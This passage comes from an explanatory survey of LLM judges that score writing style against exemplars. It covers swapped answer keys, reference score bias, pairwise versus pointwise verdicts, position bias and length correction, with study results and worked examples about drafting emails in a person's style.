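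These results seem to conflict with those of Shi and colleagues, whose references helped on open-ended tasks with many acceptable answers. The form of the verdict may explain the difference. A judge that looks for errors can penalise every departure from the reference. In a pairwise comparison, both candidates depart from it, so some unfair penalties cancel out. The same limit may also appear in Shi and colleagues' work. When they trained two models on verdicts from judges with references, both improved substantially at coding and mathematics, but one gained much less on creative tasks.

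### When the reference contradicts what the judge knows

In the news experiment the judge relied on the reference too much. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave judges deliberately wrong references and found that the judges relied on them too little.

They started with factual questions and replaced the correct answer to each with a false one. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, they changed the reference from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. A model then wrote two candidate answers, one giving each name. The judge's task was to mark a candidate correct if it agreed with the reference, so it should accept Bing Russell and reject Shere Khan.

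The table shows results for SciQ, a set of science questions, with false answers drawn at random from other questions. The last two columns break down accuracy under the swapped reference.

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Accepts the matching answer | Rejects the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |
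| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.5% | 57.2% | 18.2% | 96.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 23.1% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 18.3% | 91.2% |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 83.9% |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 74.6% |

When the reference was swapped for a false one, GPT-4o accepted answers that matched it only 14% of the time. It scored 98.5% with the original references, so it could follow the instructions. In a further test, Lee and colleagues traced the failure to the conflict between the reference and the judge's own answer. They took questions that a judge answered wrongly and used its wrong answer as the reference. The loss in accuracy almost disappeared, even though the reference was still false. Losses were also smaller when the false answer was more plausible, and on questions about facts that change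 quickly, where a model has less reason to be sure of its answer.

The researchers conclude that the problem persists in more capable judges and call it a fundamental limitation. Their data support this only if "more capable" means larger. Among the Qwen-2.5 models, the 72-billion-parameter model did far worse than the 7-billion-parameter one, perhaps because it had more scientific knowledge. But GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points on SciQ and no more than 2.8 on any of the four datasets. The "thinking" version of Qwen-3-30B, trained to reason at length before it answers, scored 85.2%, compared with 49.3% for the ordinary version.

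Such training was not enough for the small model. The thinking version of Qwen-3-4B accepted the answer that matched the reference but usually accepted the true answer as well, which was the opposite of the ordinary version's mistake. Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference only cut its loss on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1, and asking it to reason first made the loss larger. Greater capability in the broader sense does seem to fix most of the problem, even if greater size doesn't. The best judges in use at the end of 2026 are stronger than GPT-5 and probably follow a factual key reliably, but a small or cheap judge is still worth checking.

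These findings can be reconciled with those on news summaries. Gemini could not have learned in training what a particular article reported, so nothing it had learned conflicted with the reference. GPT-4o had learned the science, and its verdicts followed that instead of the reference. A reference may guide a judge most when the judge has not already learned a firm answer, though neither experiment tested this across both kinds of task.

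### A score attached to the reference

A pointwise prompt may also say what score the reference deserves, for example that it earned 10 out of 10. That number can act as an anchor. If the judge decides how far a candidate falls short of the reference and subtracts, then

score of candidate = score of reference − shortfall

A candidate with a shortfall of 2 gets 8 when the reference is labeled 10, and the same candidate gets 5 when the same reference text is labeled 7. This dependence on the label is called reference score bias. The formula is a simplification, since a real judge may shift its scores by less than the full difference between the labels or bunch them near the top of the scale.

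A uniform shift in scores leaves the ranking of candidates unchanged, so the bias is easy to miss. Shi and colleagues also had judges rate outputs one at a time from 1 to 5, and a reference raised the open models' accuracy from 67.8% to 73.6%. They calculated accuracy from which of two outputs got the higher rating, so it would not reveal a shift in every rating. Such a shift would matter a great deal to an office that sends any draft scoring 7 or more. A simple check is to run the same texts with different scores on the reference and see whether the candidates' scores move.

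Examples seldom come with scores, but calling them "excellent emails" in the prompt is much like giving them a high score. If the judge finds Ruth's emails curt, the label conflicts with its own assessment. The judge might then become lenient towards all curt writing, or it might keep its usual scale and mark down the drafts most like hers. A neutral description, such as "emails by one person", avoids this problem.

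### Exemplars of writing the judge considers bad

None of these experiments used samples of a style that the judge thought bad, so we can only infer how their results apply to that case. For example, Ruth's colleague Tom might write emails like this: "printer broken again, i kicked it, didnt help, someone ring the man". His office wants drafts in his style, and the judge has to choose between one that sounds like him and a tidy one.

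The gains that Shi and colleagues measured probably overstate what exemplars would do here. GPT-4o wrote their references and human preference set the correct verdicts, so the reference, the judge's own taste and the correct verdict must usually have agreed. Tom's emails conflict with the judge's taste. A clear explanation of how to use the samples is likely to matter at least as much as it did for reference answers, but RefMatch's explanation would be the wrong one to copy. It has the judge disregard shared wording and formatting where an output fails the instruction, and Tom's lower-case letters and missing apostrophes are a large part of his style.

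A general rubric for good writing could also do harm. In *RAVEL*, the rubric and the references supported each other because the references were professional texts. But a criterion such as "clear and correct sentences" would count against every email Tom has written. If a judge of his style needs a rubric at all, the rubric should cover only what content the reply must include, and the judge should compare the style with the exemplars.

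The news experiment suggests that a judge may treat a few samples as the full range of what a writer does. Suppose Tom sometimes writes "u" for "you", but not in any of the emails in the prompt. A draft with "u" would be true to him, but the judge might count it as a mistake. An accomplished writer's new turn of phrase can pass as skill, but any roughness missing from Tom's samples looks like a fault, which gives the tidy draft an advantage that his emails do not justify. Cho and colleagues' instruction to penalise odd text absent from the exemplars may encourage this. More exemplars, chosen to show how much the writer varies, should reduce the problem.

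The results with swapped references are the most worrying for Tom, but also the hardest to apply to his case. A judge might override his emails as GPT-4o overrode a false answer key. One reason to doubt this is that a model can know that Shere Khan is Mowgli's enemy, but there is no comparable fact about whether an email should be tidy. Another is that a judge can think an email is badly written and still recognise it as Tom's. But GPT-4o faced no real contradiction in the answer-key test either, because it only had to say whether two answers agreed.

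One earlier result looks like a case of this. On Abbas's podcast transcripts, GPT-4o usually chose its own polished continuation over the speaker's real words. The prompt mentioned that one of the two was by an AI, so GPT-4o may have been wrong about what AI writing looks like. The result is still a reason to test a judge on the rough writing it will have to judge, not just on fluent writing.

### Swapping the exemplars

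An exemplar swap tests whether the judge uses the style examples, just as swapping the answer key tests whether it uses the key. Each pair of candidate texts has one by Tom and one by his tidy colleague Priya. The judge sees every pair twice, once with Tom's emails as exemplars and once with Priya's, and its choice should change to match the exemplars.

| Exemplars shown | Right choice | A judge that always prefers tidy writing |
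|---|---|---|
| Tom's emails | Tom's text | Priya's text (wrong) |
| Priya's emails | Priya's text | Priya's text (right) |

The judge in the last column ignores the exemplars completely, but it would get a perfect score on a test with only Priya's emails. It gets 50% over both halves, which looks like guessing, and its preference is visible only when the halves are scored separately. GPT-4o's 49.8% on SciQ likewise combined 85.5% on one kind of candidate with 14.0% on the other.

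In a less extreme case, a judge might be right 96% of the time with Priya's emails and 70% of the time with Tom's. Its average is 83%, but the 26-point gap suggests a pull towards tidy writing, and the relevant figure for judging Tom's drafts is 70%. The judge got both versions right for between 66% and 70% of the pairs, depending on how much the 4% it got wrong with Priya's emails overlap with the 30% it got wrong with Tom's. The exact share is worth reporting because it measures how often the exemplars changed the verdict as they should.

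The same breakdown separates two kinds of failure. A judge that cannot tell the two writers apart will score near 50% in both halves, while one that can tell them apart but follows its own preference will score high in one half and low in the other. A judge that always picks the first candidate will also score near 50% in both halves, which is one reason to show each pair in both orders.

Adding a run without exemplars, in which the judge picks the better-written text, helps show whether the exemplars affect its verdicts. If the judge already picks Tom's text in that run, picking it again with his emails in the prompt doesn't show that it used them. The informative pairs are those where the judge's choice without exemplars differs from the choice the exemplars support. Lee and colleagues selected their false answers on the same principle, keeping only those that contradicted the judges' own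 knowledge.

Giving the judge irrelevant exemplars is a poor substitute for running it with none. In another of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the judge checked answers against source passages. The right passages reduced its false complaints from 12.4 to 7.5 per faultless answer, but passages for a different question increased them to 20.9. A judge with irrelevant exemplars may likewise find new faults in both candidates, so its verdicts would not show what it prefers without exemplars.

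The difficulty of the test depends on the choice of second writer. If Priya writes like a lawyer, most judges should be able to tell her from Tom, and a failure probably means that the judge isn't using the examples. A colleague almost as careless as Tom makes a better test of whether the judge can detect what is particular to his writing. Both sets of examples should cover the same subjects, or the verdict could change because of the topic. They should also be similar in length, because if Priya's emails are all three times as long as Tom's, a judge can pass by matching length alone.

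## Should the judge compare two candidates or score one, and does order matter?

In Cho and colleagues' authorship test, GPT-4o with five exemplars chose correctly between two candidates 89.5% of the time for students and 80.4% for journalists. When it instead rated each text from 1 to 5, the real author's text got the higher rating in only 55% of student pairs and 20% of news pairs.

The 20% result is far below chance mainly because ties didn't count as correct answers. Suppose that in 100 pairs a judge rates the real author higher in 20, the foil higher in 5, and both the same in 75. Its accuracy is 20% if ties count as failures, 57.5% if they count as half, and 80% if they are excluded. Cho and colleagues published only the accuracy with ties counted as failures. Their result shows that whole-number ratings often fail to separate two texts, but it doesn't show how good the ratings are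 when they differ.

Ties depend partly on how researchers read the score. Before a model prints a rating, it computes a probability for each possible one, and researchers can use these probabilities to calculate a weighted average. If the model puts 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 5, the weighted score is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4. A second text with probabilities of 70% and 30% gets 4.3, though both would have printed as 4. Cho and colleagues don't report trying this, and it may narrow the gap between their two formats.

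### How comparison can mislead

A judge that sees both candidates can look for differences between them, but a conspicuous, irrelevant difference may then decide the verdict. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested both formats on two sets of answers that people had already judged. One set contained ordinary answers by chat assistants. The other, an adversarial set, contained 319 pairs in which one answer followed the instruction and the other looked good but did not. The table shows how often the judge agreed with people.

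| Judge | Ordinary, scored | Ordinary, compared | Adversarial, scored | Adversarial, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

Comparing two candidates worked better than scoring one on ordinary answers, but worse on adversarial ones. Its disadvantage on the adversarial set fell from 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 for GPT-4o, so it may be small for today's much stronger models. Its lead on the ordinary set is harder to interpret because the researchers used plain ratings there, rather than the probability-weighted scores they used for the adversarial answers, and ties may again have worsened the results for plain ratings.

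Jeong and colleagues also read the judge's explanations for 100 wrong pairwise verdicts. In 64, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse text but still chose it. Their remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge analyse each candidate separately before comparing them. This raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on the adversarial set from 36.1% to 54.2%, but GPT-4o's only from 85.9% to 86.2%.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) found a larger difference between the formats after adding features that a judge likes but that don't make an answer better. These features reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences and only 9% of those based on scores. Some of that stability could be insensitivity, because a judge that gave every text a 4 would never reverse a preference.

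None of these judges had exemplars, and exemplars make it harder to tell which features are superficial. Ruth's habit of leaving out the greeting is a surface feature, but it is also one of the best signs that an email is hers. The nearest equivalent to an adversarial answer would be a draft with an attractive quality that her emails lack, such as a warm closing line. Comparing that draft with a plainer one might lead the judge to give more weight to the warmth and less to her emails.

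### What scores can and cannot do

The two formats can also disagree when the same judge uses both. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a test called SAGE from 650 questions with six answers each. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy version, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six in the hard version. Each judge compared every pair of answers in both orders, and separately scored every answer twice. The table gives results for five of the 13 judges and for people.

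| Judge | Verdict depends on order, easy | Verdict depends on order, hard | Scores match choices, easy | Scores match choices, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 68.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8% | 33.1% | 69.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 77.7% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4% | 50.2% | 70.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% | 46.2% | 38.4% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% | not tested | not tested |

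A score matched a choice if the answer with the higher average score was also the one the judge preferred in the direct comparison. On the hard set, this happened less than 42% of the time for every judge. Two unrelated sets of verdicts without ties would match half the time, so ties probably explain many of the mismatches here too. Feng and colleagues suggest that models have a poorly calibrated internal scale of quality, which would produce both ties and real contradictions. When the candidates are close, results from one format poorly predict results from the other.

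Scoring one candidate at a time works better when the differences are large. In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) built PSALM, a set of pointwise judges that measure how closely a model's output follows a literary work. They are interested in copyright, particularly the copying of style and structure that word-for-word checks miss. One judge compares writing style, for example, and another compares narrative voice. Each judge rates similarity on a five-level scale, which they convert to a number from 0 to 1.

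To check these judges, Scharrenberg and Sun wrote 50 pairs of texts, five for each of ten judges, with one pair at each level of the scale. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, judged every pair five times. More than four-fifths of the 250 scores fell within 0.1 of the intended value, and fewer than one in twenty were more than a level away. Most errors were between neighbouring levels, such as "very similar" and "moderately similar". They conclude that PSALM is more reliable at detecting very high or very low similarity than at judging borderline cases.

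Even that may be optimistic for real texts, because the same people defined the levels and wrote the test pairs to illustrate them. The result mainly shows that the judge follows their definitions consistently. PSALM's prompts also list what to compare, so each judge is closer to *J*(*E*, *R*, *a*) than to a judge given only exemplars.

Scoring is still useful because a pointwise judge, unlike a pairwise one, can reject both drafts if neither sounds like Ruth. An office could use scores to discard drafts that are clearly unlike her, then compare the rest in pairs.

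### Preferences that go in circles

Scores always give a ranking, possibly with ties, but pairwise choices can be intransitive, meaning that the judge prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a*. This could happen with three of Ruth's drafts if the judge compared the first pair on length, the second on jokes and the third on punctuation. Feng and colleagues call this shifting of criteria between pairs "situational preference".

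SAGE measures a judge's inconsistency by counting how many of its verdicts would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking. Six answers make 15 pairs, and judging each pair in both orders gives 30 verdicts. On the hard questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts needed an average of 4.1 changes and GPT-5-Chat's needed 6.7.

These figures make the judges look more prone to circles than they are, because every pair whose verdict depends on order needs at least one change for that reason alone. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25% of the 15 pairs depended on order. That accounts for 3.75 changes per question and leaves only about 0.3 for contradictions between pairs. The same subtraction leaves less than one change per question for each of the 13 judges. The subtraction may miss some circles, since the count resolves each order-dependent pair in whichever direction best fits the ranking. But verdicts that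 stayed the same when the order changed seldom contradicted one another.

Feng and colleagues also had a judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair. Order-dependence fell by 16.1% and the number of changes needed fell by 11.0%. A fixed set of exemplars might also make a judge more consistent, but SAGE did not include any.

Intransitivity matters most when someone wants to rank several drafts or methods. Comparing each one with the same rival takes few verdicts, but the ranking may depend on which rival is used. Comparing every pair avoids this but takes more verdicts. Six drafts need 30 if each pair is judged in both orders, while scoring each draft on its own takes six scores.

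### How to measure position bias

The basic test for position bias is to judge each pair twice, once in each order. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, call it a position flip when the judge picks *a* in one order and *b* in the other. They tested four small open models on 534 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark that records which answer in each pair is correct. The models flipped on 31% to 50% of the pairs.

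When a judge gave the same verdict in both orders, that verdict was correct 60% to 69% of the time. This is better than guessing, but about a third of these verdicts were still wrong. When the verdict flipped, the judges' first verdicts were correct 47% to 51% of the time. That figure is less useful, because one of the two verdicts on a flipped pair must be right, so accuracy over both orders always averages exactly 50%.

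A verdict can also change for reasons unrelated to position. To check for this, Shaik and colleagues reran 100 pairs in the same order with the model's randomness turned off. No verdict changed, whereas swapping the candidates changed between 19 and 47. Judges that run on a company's servers can be less consistent. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports verdicts that varied between identical runs even with randomness set to zero.

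Older results show why this control is worth running. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tested judges with some randomness in their output. ChatGPT changed 43% of its verdicts after a swap but only 9% when the same prompt was repeated, so position had a large effect. GPT-4 Turbo changed 18% after a swap and 14% on a repeat, so randomness could account for most of its apparent position bias.

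The size of the flip rate can also help to identify the cause. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) compares two simple models of a judge. In one, the judge has a real preference but is noisy, and picks its preferred text with probability *p* each time. It then flips with probability

2*p*(1 − *p*)

which is never more than 50%. In the other, the judge ignores the texts and picks whichever comes first with probability *q*. It flips when it picks the first text both times or the second text both times, so the probability is

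*q*² + (1 − *q*)²

which is never less than 50%. A flip rate above 50% therefore cannot come from noise alone, but one below 50% could come from either. Under the second model, the study estimates that Google's Gemma, one of its judges, followed the first position in about 88% of its choices. That corresponds to flipping on about 79% of pairs.

A full report on a judge needs more than a flip rate. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses three measures: whether the judge repeats its verdict on an identical prompt, whether it keeps its verdict when the candidates swap positions, and whether the verdicts that change with order tend to favour one position.

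### Recent figures, and why close candidates are worse

In April 2026, Lech Mazur published a benchmark in which models compare two lightly edited versions of the same story. Excluding ties, the median model changed its choice on 45% of the pairs when the order was swapped. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so on 66%, the highest rate of any model and too high for noise alone to explain. On average, the models chose the version shown first 63% of the time.

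The direction of the bias varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), three judges compared texts from SummEval, a collection of news summaries. Order affected 908 verdicts by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. In 794 of them it chose whichever text came second both times, and in only one did it choose whichever came first both times. GPT-4o mini also leaned towards the second text, in 273 of 329 cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such cases, 68 favouring the second position and 38 the first. A correction that suits one judge could therefore make another worse.

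The rates in SAGE include changes between a win and a tie, so they are not directly comparable with Mazur's. They do show that a judge's stability depends on the candidates. Every judge was less stable on the hard set, and the rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-Chat at least tripled. People were less stable on it too, but different people judged the two orders, so the human figures also include ordinary disagreement.

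A simple model explains the pattern. Let *d* be how much closer *a* seems to the exemplars than *b* does, and let *β* be the advantage the judge gives to the first position. With *a* first, the judge picks *a* if *d* + *β* is above zero. With *b* first, it picks *a* only if *d* − *β* is above zero. The two verdicts agree when the absolute value of *d* is larger than *β*. Otherwise, the judge picks whichever candidate comes first. The flip rate can therefore rise while *β* stays the same, because more of the pairs are close.

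This matters for a judge of style because the pairs used to test it are often easier than the pairs it will have to judge. One of Ruth's emails and a colleague's may be very different, while two drafts from the same software may differ in only a few words. A judge could pick Ruth's email in both orders and still choose between the drafts mostly by position. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, for example, the same model won all ten runs in both orders, but it was clearly stronger than the other model, and the study did not swap close pairs on a large scale.

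### A hundred pairs in both orders

Suppose an office wants to compare two programs, X and Y, that draft emails for Ruth. Each program answers the same 100 messages, and the judge compares the two drafts for each message twice, once in each order. It picks X's draft both times for 45 messages and Y's both times for 25. For the other 30, it picks whichever draft comes first.

| Messages | Verdict with X first | Verdict with Y first |
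|---|---|---|
| 45 | X | X |
| 25 | Y | Y |
| 30 | X | Y |
| **Share won by X** | **75%** | **45%** |

X seems to win easily when it is always shown first, but Y seems slightly better when Y is always first. Combining both orders, X gets 90 wins from the 45 pairs it wins both times and 30 from the 30 unstable pairs, so it wins 120 of 200 verdicts, or 60%. Counting each unstable pair as a tie, worth half a win, gives the same rate, since 45 + 15 = 60 out of 100.

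Judging in both orders therefore removes the average advantage of going first. Judging each pair once in a random order also does this on average, with half as many judgments, but the outcomes of the 30 unstable pairs then depend on chance, so the result would typically be about three points away from 60%. Cho and colleagues used random order when they compared their method with DITTO.

Neither procedure shows which draft sounds more like Ruth on the 30 messages with unstable verdicts. If a better judge agreed with all 70 stable verdicts and could separate the remaining pairs, X's win rate could be anywhere from 45% to 75%. Splitting the unstable pairs evenly also pulls the result towards 50%, which *Who Judges Matters* calls attenuation. If a judge chose by position on 90 pairs and chose X on the other ten, X's win rate would be only 55%, even though every informative verdict went to X.

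With the unstable pairs dropped, X wins 45 of 70, or 64%. This fairly summarizes the pairs the judge could separate, but they are not a random sample, since they are probably the ones where the drafts differ most. With several judges, the steadier judges would also supply more of the remaining verdicts. *Who Judges Matters* reports this problem in its own panel, where Qwen contributed many more stable pairs than Gemma.

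Publishing all three counts (45 for X, 25 for Y, 30 undecided) is better than publishing only the 60%, because readers can calculate the 60% from the counts and also see how often the judge didn't pick a winner.

Attempts to reduce the instability itself have had modest success so far. In SAGE, pooling the verdicts of three strong models reduced order-dependence on the hard set by only 2% compared with the best of the three. A debate between several copies of one small model raised its order-dependence from 39% to 65%. Shaik and colleagues tried to predict flips from a model's internal activations, so that a user would know which pairs to run again. Given one pair that flipped and one that didn't, their predictor rated the flipped pair as more likely to flip between 62% and 85% of the time. The predictor is useful but not accurate enough to replace the second run, and it requires access to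 the model's internals.

### The order of the exemplars

In the prompt that Cho and colleagues used, five exemplars of the author's writing come first, followed by option A, option B and the question. A judge might therefore favour option A because it comes before option B or because it directly follows the exemplars. Judging in both orders balances the two effects but can't separate them, because the exemplars stay in place and whichever candidate is shown first still follows them.

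The order of the exemplars could also matter. If the judge gives most weight to the last one it reads, putting the "Nobody has claimed responsibility" email last might favour drafts with a blunt final sentence, while putting the "Please convey my regret in whatever quantity is customary" email last might favour more elaborate ones. Running the candidates in both orders would not reveal this, because the same exemplar would come last in both runs. Pointwise judging would not avoid it either.

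Cho and colleagues sampled the exemplars from seven of each author's texts, so the order may have varied by chance, but they give no results by order. The judges in Shaikh's, Jangra's and Tran's studies saw only one exemplar, so there was no order to vary. None of these studies directly tests exemplar order or how far the exemplars should be from each candidate, though a direct test may exist elsewhere.

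A test of whether exemplar order matters would be easy to run. With five exemplars, five rotations put each one last once, and judging both candidate orders for each rotation takes ten verdicts per pair. If rotating the exemplars changes the verdict no more often than repeating an identical prompt does, their order can safely be ignored for that judge. Running the same pairs with the exemplars after the candidates instead of before them would test the effect of distance.

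## Does the judge mistake length or shared wording for resemblance?

Showing the judge each pair in both orders doesn't control for length, shared phrases or shared topics, because these stay the same when the drafts swap places. A judge could choose the effusive reply to Sam both times because it is longer. All three can still be evidence, though, because each can be part of a real resemblance. Ruth's emails are short, for example, and people do repeat their favourite phrases.

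### Taking length out of the verdict

The best-known correction for length comes from AlpacaEval, an early automatic test of chat assistants. A model answers 805 instructions, and a judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how much length mattered by having GPT-4 Turbo compete with its own ordinary answers.

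| Instruction to GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Give as much detail as possible | 64.3% | 51.6% |

The correction estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. It starts with a regression fitted to the judge's verdicts:

probability of winning = logistic(*M* + *φ* tanh(*Δ*/*s*) + *T*)

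*M* is the difference between the two models, and *T* adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. *Δ* is the length of the model's answer minus that of the baseline's, and *s* is the standard deviation of these differences. The logistic function turns the total into a probability, with zero giving 50%. The tanh function levels off, so extra words count for less once the gap is large. The regression estimates *φ*, the strength of the length effect. Setting *Δ* to zero removes the length term and gives the corrected win rate.

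This correction brought AlpacaEval's ranking of models closer to one based on users' votes, raising the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. But when the researchers cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, a first version of the correction raised its win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%, because it treated the losses as an effect of length. Limiting the size of *φ* reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that asking a model for longer or shorter answers could still move its corrected win rate between 23% and 29%.

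### Do current judges still favour longer text?

Studies from 2026 give different answers, partly because they measure different things. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) compared twelve judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time, and the annotators chose it 60.2% of the time. The human figure is a better baseline than 50% because longer answers are often better. On overall quality, judges and annotators chose the longer answer equally often when the lengths differed by less than a quarter. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, the judges chose it 9.1 percentage points more often than the annotators did.

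The gap also varied by criterion, from 1.4 points for relevance to 6.5 for naturalness. Naturalness meant how human an answer sounded, so it is the criterion closest to style. But longer answers also differ in content, so length may not be the whole cause.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had newer judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rank eight models' answers to 620 questions from doctors. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places, after the researchers adjusted for which model wrote it. Completeness was one of the criteria, so longer answers may have ranked higher because they were more complete. The researchers had not finished comparing the rankings with doctors' opinions, so the result shows an association and not necessarily a bias. They also describe an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which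 some judges gave long answers high scores even when the answers belonged to unrelated questions. Completeness is less likely to explain those scores, since extra length can't make an answer relevant.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, seem to contradict this. They found correlations of only 0.0004 to 0.0103 between difference in length and verdict across 21 judges. They warn against generalising beyond their one prompt. The values are also suspiciously small. On a benchmark of 2,391 comparisons, two unrelated quantities would typically show a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction by chance. And if longer answers are sometimes better, even a fair judge should show some correlation. The calculation may have missed an effect, so it is weak evidence that length no longer affects verdicts.

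A clearer test changes an answer's length but keeps its content. Ye and colleagues did this by having a model lengthen one of two answers, then checking whether the verdict changed. Soumik (2026), in another paper called *Judging the Judges*, used 50 pairs in which one text was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better. The table shows the share of verdicts for the longer text minus the share for the shorter one. It also shows the share for markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) minus the share for plain prose with the same content.

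| Judge | Longer over shorter | Markdown over plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three of the judges clearly favoured length. With only 50 pairs, the small negative scores of the other two could be due to chance. Most of the judges favoured markdown even more strongly than length, while two people who looked at 30 of the pairs chose the markdown version only 57% of the time on average. A draft with bullet points might therefore have an advantage even if the exemplars contain none.

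Asking the judge to ignore length is not a reliable fix. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) added this instruction to the prompts of four judges, and between 97% and 99% of their verdicts stayed the same. The test can't show whether the instruction didn't work or length hadn't influenced the verdicts in the first place.

Length bias is therefore still worth checking for in each judge, especially when one candidate is much longer than the other. None of these judges had reference examples, and such examples could weaken the bias by showing what length is wanted.

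### When length belongs to the target

Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their correction assumes the user wants to compare answers as if they were equally long. That assumption can be wrong when the judge is given exemplars. Suppose Tom's tidy colleague Priya writes emails that average 40 words. Program X drafts replies in her name of about 45 words, and program Y drafts replies of about 150. Other things being equal, X's drafts are more like hers, and a judge should give them credit for it.

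Suppose a good judge picks X's draft 80% of the time. The regression adds effects in log-odds, where 80% is 1.39. Say that 0.98 of this comes from X's draft being closer to the references in length, and 0.41 from everything else about its style. Setting the length term to zero leaves 0.41, a win rate of 60%. The judge had no bias, so the correction has removed part of the resemblance, even though the drop from 80% to 60% would look like the removal of a bias.

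Now suppose a different judge favors long text and picks X only 40% of the time. The same correction might raise that rate to 60%, which is an improvement but still too low, because the correction gives X no credit for writing at Priya's usual length.

A better control would measure each candidate's distance from the exemplars' typical length. The version below is a suggestion made here, not a published method, and it still needs testing. For a candidate *x*, the distance is

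*D*(*x*) = |ln(words in *x* ÷ typical words in the exemplars)|

The logarithm makes half the typical length as far away as double. For Priya's typical 40 words, the distances are:

| Candidate's length | Distance from 40 words |
|---|---|
| 20 words | 0.69 |
| 45 words | 0.12 |
| 80 words | 0.69 |
| 150 words | 1.32 |

The 45-word draft is much closer to the references in length than the 150-word one, so preferring it isn't a sign of bias. The 20-word and 80-word drafts are equally far from the references' length, so a judge that keeps choosing the longer draft in pairs like that probably has a length bias. The two drafts in each pair should otherwise be as alike as possible, for example two versions of one draft. Even then, an 80-word draft gives the judge more of the style to recognise, so a slight preference for it could be reasonable.

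One check for length bias is to score the judge separately on pairs where the closer candidate is shorter and pairs where it is longer. If the judge picks the closer candidate in 65 of 100 pairs of the first kind and 90 of 100 of the second, the 25-point gap suggests a bias towards longer text. Both groups need plenty of pairs. Dubois and colleagues tried averaging win rates over longer and shorter answers, and found that the method was easy to exploit when one group was small.

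If every candidate is longer than the exemplars, the shorter one is always closer to them in length, so a judge that simply prefers short drafts makes the same choices as one that matches the length of Priya's emails. Swapping the exemplars can distinguish the two. With exemplars by a colleague who averages 160 words, the 150-word draft is at a distance of 0.06 and the 45-word draft at 1.27, so a judge that responds to the exemplars' length should now prefer the 150-word draft.

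The judge should not automatically penalize a reply for being far from the typical length, because the right length also depends on the task. If Sam asked Priya to explain the whole budget, 150 words might be short for her. Exemplars that answer similar requests give a better idea of the right length. If her exemplars range from 10 words to 200, there is no typical length to compare against.

Matching the lengths of answers is simpler than correcting for length when the aim is to judge everything else. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval that does this by comparing answers with references of similar length.

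### Verdicts and word overlap

*Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied how verdicts vary with the number of words and short phrases that two texts share. Nine small judges, the largest with 12 billion parameters, chose between a human-written summary and a model's summary of the same article. The human summaries had 95 to 105 words, and the models were asked for about 100, which limited the influence of length. The researchers scored overlap from 0 to 1 by averaging four standard measures, and showed the judges each pair in both orders.

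Eight of the nine judges preferred the model's summary most strongly when it shared few words with the human one. As overlap rose, more of the verdicts depended on the summaries' position. The judges rarely chose the human summary at any level of overlap.

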